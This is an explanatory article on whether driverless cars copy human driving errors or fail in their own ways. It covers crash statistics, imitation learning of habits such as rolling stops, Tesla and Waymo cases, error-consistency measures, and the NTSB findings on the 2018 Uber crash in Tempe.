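# Do driverless cars repeat human driving errors or fail in their own ways, and how should their readiness be tested?

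## How driverless cars drive, and what it means to share a human error

A driverless car is a road vehicle whose hardware and software do all the driving within stated conditions, with no person supervising. Engineers and regulators call this combination an automated driving system, or ADS. The best-known driverless cars are robotaxis, which carry passengers around parts of a city with an empty driver's seat. Waymo, the leading operator, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that its cars have covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) describes an index that gives most weight to paid driverless trips. Three Chinese services, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, rank well ahead of Tesla and Zoox in that index.

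Advocates promote driverless cars as a remedy for human error. Sceptics answer that software learning from human drivers may pick up their mistakes, or that it will make mistakes few people would make. Both sides use the word "error" loosely, and much of their disagreement depends on what would count as the same error in a person and a machine.

### Driverless cars and driver assistance

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into numbered levels. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the same levels in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system can handle both at once, but the driver must stay fully engaged. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but a person in the driver's seat must take over when prompted.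 A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, needs nobody ready to take over as long as it stays within its limits. A Level 5 system would drive in all conditions, but nobody has built one.

An ADS starts at Level 3. Everything below that is driver assistance, including the Level 2 system that Tesla sells to private owners as Full Self-Driving. Tesla runs its robotaxi service separately. A Level 2 system needs a person to supervise it, which is hard to do well. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that monotony wears down attention and many drivers trust the technology too much. A Level 2 crash can usually be blamed on the software that misjudged the road, the person who should have caught the mistake, or both, so it is weak evidence about how an ADS performs alone.

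### From sensors to steering

Suppose a robotaxi is approaching a parked van, and a child is about to step out from behind it. The ADS has to detect the child, predict where the child may go, choose a path and speed, and brake and steer to follow them. It repeats these steps many times a second.

Detection starts with the sensors. Cameras capture colour and text, so the system can read signs and traffic lights. Lidar bounces laser light off surrounding objects to measure their distance and build a three-dimensional outline of the scene. Radar measures speed and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust that would block a camera's view. Waymo combines all three, while Tesla relies on cameras alone, and the two companies openly disagree about whether cameras are enough.

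Most robotaxi operators also give the car a detailed map made in advance. Waymo treats the map as a "prior", an expectation that live sensor data can confirm or override. Because the map already shows the permanent layout, the onboard computer can use its processing power for whatever has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

In the next stage, prediction, the system forecasts several things each road user might do and estimates how likely each one is. The child, for example, may stop at the edge of the van or run on. Planning then compares possible paths for the car against those forecasts, and control converts the chosen path into commands to the brakes, motor and steering. A failure at any of these stages can lead to the same collision, so people can infer little about the cause of a crash from its type.

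The operating domain (formally, the operational design domain) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times in which the developer has designed the ADS to drive. A Level 4 car must recognise when conditions fall outside this domain and bring itself to a safe stop. Any fair comparison with human drivers must be limited to the same conditions, since their records include icy rural roads that a robotaxi may never drive on.

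Remote assistance leaves some room for ordinary human error in a driverless service. When the car cannot interpret a scene, remote staff answer its questions or suggest a path, though they do not steer it moment by moment. These workers can misread a camera image like anybody else. US regulators are still working out what to ask of operators on remote assistance. It is among the subjects of a July 2026 docket that, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), begins the first update of federal guidance on automated vehicles since 2017.

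### Separate modules and end-to-end training

Early developers divided the work among many specialised programs. One detected pedestrians, another tracked cars, another detected when a light turned green, and programmers decided what each should pass to the next. The planning program might receive a short list of facts about a nearby vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Engineers could check every stage, but the planning program had no access to information left off the list.

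End-to-end training removes the hand-written lists. Engineers feed recorded sensor data through the whole network, compare its output with the action taken in the recording, and send the correction back through every layer. The parts that perceive the scene learn to pass on whatever helps the final driving decision. If the recorded actions came from human drivers, this is called imitation learning, and it is the most direct way the network could pick up a human habit.

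In the purest end-to-end design, a single network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are the main companies pursuing this approach, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said the company dropped its modular code because "codifying human values was really difficult". In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he says most rivals still keep perception, planning and control separate.

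That description is out of date for Waymo. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with a few large learned components. A fast one combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects and their properties. A slower one, a vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text), interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can signal that the car should turn around when a vehicle is burning ahead, even if the lane beside it is clear. A third component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car. Engineers train these components together, end to end. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it.

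"End-to-end" therefore describes how a system is trained, and a system with distinct modules can be trained this way too. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* makes this case and points out that Wayve's own diagrams include a "safety expert sub-system", which seems similar to Waymo's extra components. Waymo maintains that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety standard at its scale. It may well be right, but as Axios observed, it also has a commercial interest in a standard that rewards years of testing.

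The design affects how easily an investigator can find the cause of an error and how much the system's driving is based on human driving. If a system produces a list of detected objects, an engineer can check whether the child behind the van was on it. This is much harder to check in a single network. Waymo says it once relied heavily on manual driving data, but that its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage, and that it also trains the software in simulation with rewards and penalties (reinforcement learning). This probably reduces the influence of human habits on the software but doesn't eliminate it.

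### Where the 94% figure comes from

The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes comes from a federal survey. Between 2005 and 2007, investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 US crashes involving light vehicles, a weighted sample representing about 2.19 million crashes nationwide. They normally assigned each crash a single "critical reason". NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) attributes 94% of these reasons to the driver, 2% to the vehicle and 2% to the environment, with the rest unknown. The website Visual Expert traces a similar, older figure to a 1979 study in which driver error contributed to 92.6% of accidents.

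The driver's share breaks down as follows.

| Type of driver error | Share of driver-assigned crashes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | Inattention, distraction, not looking properly |
| Decision | 33% | Driving too fast for conditions, misjudging a gap |
| Performance | 11% | Overcorrecting, poor control of direction |
| Non-performance | 7% | Mostly falling asleep |
| Other | 8% | |

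NHTSA defined the critical reason as the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent, often the last failure in the chain. It warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) criticizes how often people quote the 94% figure without that warning.

Suppose a driver turns left at a junction where a hedge hides the oncoming lane, and a car travelling well over the speed limit hits her. An investigator could reasonably record that she did not look properly, but that explanation leaves out other causes. The crash might not have happened if someone had trimmed the hedge, the other car had kept to the limit, or the city had installed a traffic light. Her error was the last of several conditions necessary for the crash. An ADS in her place would face the same hedge and the same speeding car.

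The survey's investigators inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they mostly found visible faults such as worn tyres. The 2% attributed to vehicles may therefore be somewhat low.

The figure also doesn't measure how many crashes driverless cars would prevent. The survey sampled crashes, so it leaves out the far more numerous occasions when a driver noticed a hazard and avoided it. A machine that never dozed off but lacked some of that skill at avoiding hazards would prevent some of the crashes in the 94% and cause new ones. It might also repeat some of the old ones. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) used the same survey data to examine that possibility in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*

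### Three senses of "the same error"

When people say that a driverless car made a human mistake, they may mean that the outcome was the same, such as running into the back of a stopped vehicle. This comparison is the easiest to make and the least informative, because the causes can differ. A person may hit the vehicle because he was looking at his phone, while an ADS may have tracked it perfectly but wrongly predicted that it was about to pull away.

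A stricter claim is that the cause was the same. Whether that is true depends heavily on how finely one describes the cause. "Late recognition" fits both a tired driver who noticed a pedestrian too late and an ADS that was slow to classify a person carrying a large sheet of plywood. Described more closely, the two failures have little in common, because only the driver's attention lapsed. Depending on how coarse the label is, almost every machine failure has a human counterpart or almost none does. A workable middle course is to ask whether an attentive human driver could have failed for much the same reason, and to classify the failure as machine-specific if not.

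Researchers can also compare the occasions, meaning the particular scenes in which each driver fails. Low sun over a crossing might make both a person and a camera fail. The plywood might make only the machine fail, and a long dull stretch of motorway only the person. If people and machines fail in the same scenes, developers can build a good test from the places and situations where people already crash, but if the scenes differ, a car could pass every item on that test and still be unready.

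None of these similarities proves that the machine got its error from people. Fog is difficult for both eyes and cameras, which may fail in it independently. An error is inherited only if the system has it because its developers trained it on human driving or modeled its design on it. To show that an ADS inherited a habit of following other cars too closely, one would want evidence that the drivers in its training data did so and, ideally, that the habit disappears when engineers retrain the system on different data.

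### Measuring whether errors coincide

Vision researchers have a measure for the overlap of occasions. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, called it error consistency. Their starting point was that two observers can score equally well while failing on entirely different items, so accuracy cannot show whether they work in the same way. Counting agreements is not enough either. Two observers who are nearly always right will agree nearly always, by chance alone. The measure, known as kappa, corrects for this:

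kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means both succeed or both fail on an item. A kappa of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items, 0 means their failures overlap no more than expected by chance, and a negative value means they tend to fail on different items.

Suppose a person and an automated driving system (ADS) face the same 1,000 traffic scenes. Each fails in 10% of all the scenes, and both fail in 6%.

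| | ADS succeeds | ADS fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person succeeds | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Person fails | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The two both succeed in 860 of the 1,000 scenes and both fail in 60, so observed agreement is 0.92. If their failures were independent, both would succeed in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the scenes and both would fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes chance agreement 0.82. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. If they never failed together, observed agreement would be 0.80 and kappa about −0.11. The 10% failure rates alone can't show whether failures are mostly shared, independent, or never shared.

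When both parties fail at the same rate, kappa equals the share of failures they have in common (here 60%) minus the failure rate, all divided by one minus the failure rate. If failures are very rare, kappa is therefore close to that share.

Kappa is harder to interpret when failure rates differ. Suppose the person still fails in 10% of scenes but the ADS fails in only 2%, all of them scenes where the person also fails. Observed agreement is again 0.92, chance agreement is 0.884, and kappa is only about 0.31. A low value can therefore mean that the ADS fails in different scenes or that it fails less often. Anyone using kappa on a system that is safer than people should report the table of counts with it.

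Geirhos and colleagues showed people images for a fifth of a second each, asked them to sort each one into one of 16 categories, and gave the same images to 16 standard image-recognition networks. On line drawings, and on pictures in which an object's texture conflicted with its shape, consistency between people and networks was close to zero. People agreed with one another well beyond chance, and the networks agreed with one another even more. The networks date from 2020 or earlier and sorted still pictures, so the result cannot be applied to a modern ADS, but it does show that systems of similar competence can have quite different weaknesses. A high kappa is necessary for two systems to work in the same way, but it does not establish that they do.

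### What road records contain

The calculation requires both parties to face exactly the same scenes and each to fail often enough to leave a pattern. Public roads seldom meet these requirements, because traffic never repeats itself exactly and serious failures are rare. IIHS counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Simulators and test tracks can present the same scene to many drivers. For real crashes, researchers rely on two kinds of record, both made for other purposes.

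Police reports are the main source of data on human drivers' crashes. An officer typically records when and where the crash happened, which vehicles and people were involved, how they collided, who was hurt and what seems to have contributed, often relying on the accounts of those involved. US drivers generally have to report a crash if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, though the threshold varies by state. Many don't, either because they can't be bothered or because they fear a higher insurance premium. According to the IIHS, around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

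National data on driverless-car crashes come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021. It requires named companies to report crashes on public roads if an automated driving system (ADS) or a Level 2 driver-assistance system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies have five days to report an ADS crash if someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report if the expected damage exceeds $1,000, or if the damage is lower but the car crashed alone or struck something. The order counts prototypes with a safety driver on board as ADS vehicles, so some of these crashes had a person at the wheel.

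Each report gives the vehicle, the month, the road conditions, the object struck and a short narrative. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the narrative, the software version and whether the car was inside its operating domain. They don't have to state how many cars they run or how far those cars drive, and first reports may contain unverified claims, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains. NHTSA regards the order as an early-warning system for defects. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it declined to add mileage, saying the programme was not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies.

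Researchers comparing the two records must therefore judge which ADS crashes are police-reportable, meaning that an ordinary driver would have reported them. This judgement is partly subjective. For instance, IIHS coded a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

Crash outcomes are reasonably clear in such data, but causes are harder to determine. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) describes how NHTSA analysts used the narratives and damage reports to assign a crash type to each of 1,493 ADS crashes. In one narrative from that set, a car crossing a parking lot touched a chain hanging between two sections. The narrative doesn't show whether the sensors missed the chain, the software classified it as harmless, or the planner predicted that the car would clear it. Neither the police nor NHTSA collects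 scenes that ended without a crash, so nobody can tell from these files how many human drivers would have stopped for the same chain.

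## The view that driverless cars will repeat human mistakes

People who expect driverless cars to repeat human mistakes argue that the cars will take many of the same risks as human drivers, because their software learned to drive from people or because their designers want them to keep up with traffic. Many crashes begin when a driver chooses to take a small risk, such as doing 45 mph in a 30 mph zone or creeping through a stop sign. The driver has usually seen the road well enough, so better sensors would not change that choice.

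### The 2020 IIHS study

Mueller and colleagues at IIHS asked how many crashes would remain if driverless cars saw the road better than people but took the same risks. They reviewed the case files of more than 5,000 police-reported crashes from the federal survey behind the 94% figure. Mueller (2022) explained in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* that the survey included only crashes that happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, brought out emergency medical services and left at least one vehicle needing a tow. Because it left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when drunk and drowsy driving is most common, the study may understate the role of driver incapacitation.

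The IIHS team counted every driver-related factor in each file rather than relying on the single critical reason. This matters in one case from Mueller's talk. On a rainy morning, a Toyota Camry travelling near the speed limit hit standing water on a downhill curve, spun across the road and struck a utility pole. Investigators gave bald rear tyres as the critical reason, which makes this a vehicle failure, but they also noted that the driver was going too fast for the conditions.

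The team sorted the driver-related factors into five categories.

| Category | Examples | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, a blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% (counting only crashes with no other type of driver error) |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another vehicle's speed | 17% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
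| Execution and performance | A poor evasive manoeuvre, overcorrecting | 23% |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% |

The researchers then assumed that driverless cars would prevent all crashes caused only by a perception error and all those with an incapacitated driver, which would remove 33% of crashes and leave 67%. The shares for predicting, planning and execution add up to more than 67% because many crashes involved several kinds of error. The 67% also includes some crashes that the team judged unavoidable, such as those that follow a tyre blowout. Speeding was a factor in 23% of all the crashes and illegal manoeuvres in 15%.

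IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) makes some assumptions that favor the technology: every vehicle on the road drives itself, its sensors work perfectly and its systems never malfunction. The Next Web (2020) reported that Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, objected that even the one-third estimate gave driverless cars too much credit.

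Another assumption is harsh, because the 67% of crashes would remain only if the cars predicted, decided and steered no better than people do. IIHS never forecast that. Study co-author Jessica Cicchino said in a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal that the aim was to show what happens "if you don't deal with those issues". This condition tended to be left out, as in the same story's opening statement that self-driving cars could likely prevent only a third of crashes.

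IIHS illustrated the study with a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The software had trouble identifying her, then failed to predict that she would cross and to take the right evasive action. The crash shows that a driverless car must do more than detect people. It is weaker evidence that driverless cars repeat human errors, since an attentive person would probably not have struggled to recognise a woman at the side of the road.

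### The industry's reply

On the day of the release, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE, 2020), a coalition of self-driving companies and advocacy groups, objected that developers can program a car never to speed or break traffic law. PAVE said that those behaviours accounted for 38% of crashes in the study, so law-abiding cars would prevent 72%. That total adds the 38% to a starting figure of 34%, which comes from the figures IIHS first released. Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* lists those figures, which put perception errors a point higher than the published paper does.

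PAVE was right that a car need not copy human speeding, but its 72% figure is doubtful. The 38% equals the published figures for speeding and illegal manoeuvres added together, so a crash that involved both would count twice. Removing one factor doesn't always prevent the crash either, since a speeding driver may also have misjudged a gap. A legal speed can still be too fast. The Camry was close to the limit when it skidded, and a driverless car that kept strictly to the limit on the same bald tyres might well have skidded too. Mueller calls obeying traffic laws "a starting point". IIHS wanted cars to slow down more than a person would near crowds of pedestrians or in poor visibility.

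The figure could also be too low. Companies told Reuters that their cars would avoid bad evasive manoeuvres as well (Bellon, 2020, *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crash Prevention*), and PAVE's sum does not include crashes prevented that way. PAVE conceded that anyone estimating the eventual effect is guessing.

IIHS and PAVE were closer on the main point than the headlines suggested. IIHS accepted, in an Associated Press story that NDTV carried, that cars obeying every traffic law would prevent more crashes. The two groups differed over what developers would build. IIHS expected pressure from riders who want to arrive sooner. PAVE replied that no developer had even hinted at letting riders trade safety for speed, as Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reported. In *Autonomous Vehicle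 Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues at Berkeley thought automation would probably remove reckless, impaired and distracted driving, but doubted its value in crashes for which no driver is directly responsible.

The one-third figure is no longer a credible upper limit. IIHS's own 2026 research, which the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) welcomed, found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The 2020 study is still useful as a list of the human choices that developers have to keep out of the software.

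### How a network learns a bad habit

In imitation learning, engineers collect many pairs of a recorded scene *s* and the action *a* that the human driver took in it. The network gives every possible action a probability. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, written θ, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximise over θ: the sum of log p_θ(a | s) across all recorded pairs

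The formula contains no term for the law or for safety. An action scores well if people took it.

Suppose 30% of the recorded drivers roll through a certain kind of stop sign and 70% stop. If the network gives rolling a probability q, its average score per example is 0.3 log q + 0.7 log(1 − q). The score is highest where 0.3/q = 0.7/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.3. With natural logarithms, a network that matches the drivers scores about −0.61, while one that gives rolling only a 1% chance scores about −1.39. Further training would raise the second network's probability of rolling towards 30%.

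How often the car rolls instead of stopping depends on how engineers turn probabilities into actions. If the car picks actions at random in proportion to their probabilities, it rolls 30% of the time. If it always takes the most probable action, it always stops, even though rolling still has a 30% probability in its model.

Real drivers, though, are more likely to roll through a junction when it is empty. Suppose half the junctions in the recordings are empty, and drivers roll through 55% of the empty ones and 5% of the busy ones. The overall rate is still 30%. A network that can tell the two kinds of junction apart will learn both rates. A car that takes the most probable action will then roll through every empty junction and stop at every busy one, so an examiner who tested it only at busy junctions would not see the fault.

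Mobileye, which supplies driving systems and competes with Tesla, uses the same example to argue against end-to-end training. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, its chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Shwartz, complain that the training objective favours "common & incorrect" driving over "rare & correct" driving. Mobileye has a commercial interest in this claim, but the mathematics supports it.

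Tesla provides a real case, with numbers far more lopsided than 30%. In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which he said had learned from video and had no line of code telling it to stop at a stop sign. At one junction the car slowed down, drove over the painted line and carried on. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who was in the car, said only 0.5% of people in Tesla's data stop. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

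This is close to the evidence needed to show that a car learned an error from human drivers. The drivers in the data had the habit, the car showed it, and the company had to intervene to suppress it. However, the car's behavior was observed on a single drive, and Tesla has not published a comparison of the network trained with and without the extra stops.

Imitation is likely to pass on some human errors much more readily than others. A driver who brakes late because he is looking at his phone leaves a late stop in the recording, but nothing in the road scene explains it. Across millions of examples such lapses look like noise, and a car that takes the most probable action will mostly ignore them. A habit is different because drivers repeat it in scenes that look alike. Imitation should therefore filter out much of the inattention in the IIHS categories while preserving speeding, close following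 and rolling stops, which belong under planning and deciding. This is the best argument for expecting inherited errors, and it holds even if the car's sensors are perfect. (Errors that build up when an imitating system leaves familiar situations are a separate matter, with little resemblance to human driving.)

### Keeping the habit out

The simplest precaution is to choose the recordings carefully. Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing for European approval of its supervised system, describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". Engineers can easily discard obvious recklessness, but a habit that almost everyone has is harder to remove. If Elluswamy's figure is right, about 50 of 10,000 recorded approaches to a stop sign would include a full stop, so engineers would have to repeat those few in training, stage new ones or create them artificially.

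Good outcomes are also a poor guide to whether someone drove safely. If a driver passes a parked van too fast and no child is behind it, the recording looks flawless, and a filter that removes crashes and hard braking will keep it.

Another precaution is to train the software in simulation, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions or broken rules. A car can learn to make full stops this way even if people rarely make them. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz compare this method to the training of chatbots, whose developers add a reward to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes how Mobileye also trains its software alongside simulated road users, so that it learns how its decisions affect theirs. But someone has to set the size of each reward and penalty. If the reward for saving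 three seconds is larger than the penalty for rolling through a stop sign, the car will learn to roll through, for much the same reason that people do.

Engineers can also constrain the learned software with fixed rules. For example, a rule can require a full stop at a stop sign regardless of the network's output. Mobileye uses a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to separate acceptable manoeuvres from unacceptable ones. But rules only cover situations that people anticipated, and traffic laws sometimes conflict.

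Current systems combine these methods in different proportions. Waymo combines rewards in training with its onboard layer of checks, and Mobileye also uses rewards and rules. In its filing, Tesla puts much more weight on imitation. It says that obedience to traffic rules emerges from the learning, and argues that the network is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". Since the filing concerns a Level 2 product, it is only indirect evidence about Tesla's robotaxis. Outsiders generally can't see which recordings a company discards or how it sets its rewards, so they have to judge by how the cars drive.

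### Habits that designers choose

A car can drive like a person without having learned to do so from people. Tesla's discontinued rolling-stop feature is a clear example. Tesla released it in October 2020 to a limited group of owners testing Full Self-Driving. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the feature let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions held. The conditions included that the owner had enabled the feature in the settings, the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

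Four months earlier, PAVE had said that no developer would offer riders such a trade. PAVE could fairly reply that its assurance did not cover Tesla's product, which was driver assistance. Still, Tesla had built the option that IIHS feared by specifying the conditions under which a sensible person might roll through a stop. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature.

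The behaviour came back. In February 2023 Tesla recalled nearly 363,000 cars, and Fortune (2023) reported that the notice again listed incomplete stops, along with a failure to always follow speed limits. That August, version 12 rolled over a stop line. The 2020 version of the behaviour was a separate feature that engineers could switch off, but in version 12 it was spread through a trained network, so Tesla had to train against it.

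The dispute is now about speed limits. In its European filing, Tesla asks for permission to exceed the detected limit in some cases so that the car can match surrounding traffic. It supports the request with 708 randomly selected European samples in which the system exceeded the limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. That is reassuring about extreme speeding, but it can't show that the system avoids human error, because the standard is the speed of human drivers, and a car that copied their speeding exactly would meet it.

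Johanna.be, a Belgian road-safety group, tested Tesla's supervised self-driving system over about 400 km in July 2026. The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026) reported that the car was cautious and courteous around pedestrians but averaged 44 km/h in the 30 km/h zones where it sped. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* adds that it exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested. Jalopnik's headline likens this to human driving, which may be right, but in 90% of those zones the screen showed a limit of 50 km/h, even when the system had just read a 30 km/h sign correctly. If the planning software was also using 50 km/h, the car sped because it had the wrong limit, which is rarely why people speed. The test was small and run by an advocacy group, and it can't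 show which explanation is right.

### Assertive robotaxis

Waymo's robotaxis have also begun to drive more like humans. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, described cars in San Francisco that used to let everybody else go first and now took their turn. Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", which he called necessary for expanding in such a busy city. He argued that passive cars disrupt traffic, and gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. The law forbids crossing a double yellow line, but it also forbids obstructing traffic. A human driver would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

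Designers chose this behaviour, and some of it is reasonable, such as not leaving a car stuck behind a parked truck for ten minutes. Other behaviour is harder to defend. Bindley reports lane changes without a signal, a car that accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had cleared its front, and an illegal U-turn in front of police in San Bruno. One resident had heard from a friend about a rolling stop. Waymo says that it designs its cars to stop fully and respect the rules of the road, and Bindley told NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that the company denied any intention to make them bend rules. These are anecdotes, with no count of how often the cars do such things or whether they do them more than people. The evidence establishes that Waymo tuned its cars towards human driving, but not that the tuning caused the violations.

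A more recent case shows how easy it could be to misjudge the cause of an error. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* reports that two police cars were weaving across a California freeway to slow traffic for workers standing in the road ahead when a Waymo tried to pass them on the left. An impatient person might do that, but it is just as possible that the software didn't understand what the police cars were doing.

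The same uncertainty applies to red lights. NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla's supervised system, covering about 2.9 million cars (*ODI Resume*, 2025). Carrier Management (2025) counted 58 reports, including six in which a car entered a junction against a red light and then crashed. People run red lights too, but a system that misread the signal could crash in the same way.

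### Testing for copied habits

Tests can help show whether a car rolls through stop signs because of a programmed feature or a learned habit. An examiner could send the car through hundreds of stop-sign junctions with good visibility and no one around, record its lowest speed at each, and then change one detail at a time. A programmed feature like Tesla's would switch off abruptly when one of its conditions wasn't met, for instance on a road with a 35 mph limit. A learned habit would more likely fade gradually as the junction got busier, as it does in people. The company's engineers could also test for a learned habit by retraining the network on recordings without it.

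Once driverless cars are on the road, their traffic violations are more informative than their crashes. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the state's motor vehicle department reviews each notice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). An officer has to see the violation, so most rolling stops on quiet streets won't lead to a notice. Even fewer would appear in crash reports. Tesla's rolling-stop feature was on the road for 15 months without any crash that the company knew of.

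## The view that driverless cars fail in ways people do not

People who expect driverless cars to fail in their own ways point to how the software works. An automated driving system (ADS) never gets sleepy or looks at a phone, but it labels objects, tracks them and forecasts their paths by methods that have little in common with human sight. Any of these steps can fail in a scene that an attentive person would find easy. The resulting collision may look ordinary, so the evidence for this view comes mostly from investigations that reconstructed what the software was doing.

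### Unstable labels and the death in Tempe

Prediction software depends heavily on labels. It forecasts that an object labelled as a car will follow its lane, and that one labelled as a pedestrian at a crossing will walk across. If an object fits no category well, its label may change from one moment to the next, and the forecast changes with it.

This happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the US. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes the car's record of the seconds before the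 crash.

| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
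| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software forecast an object's path by combining its past positions with a goal typical of its label. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions. A single position doesn't show a direction of travel, so after most label changes the software treated Herzberg as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the software forecast that she would travel along the left lane. No forecast put her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

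A person might also be unsure whether a distant shape is a cyclist or somebody on foot, but would remember that it had been moving from left to right. The correct label would have helped only if Uber's software had kept it long enough to predict a crossing from the pedestrian's movement, because the software was not designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

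The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, did not brake for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During the delay, the software would check the hazard and the operator could take over, although nothing alerted her to do so. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

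Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the factory system switched on and its sensors working ideally. The car missed her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The failure was therefore in Uber's design, and Volvo's much simpler system might have prevented the crash.

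The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. It gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of operators at work. Research that NTSB cites found that people get worse at catching an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer.

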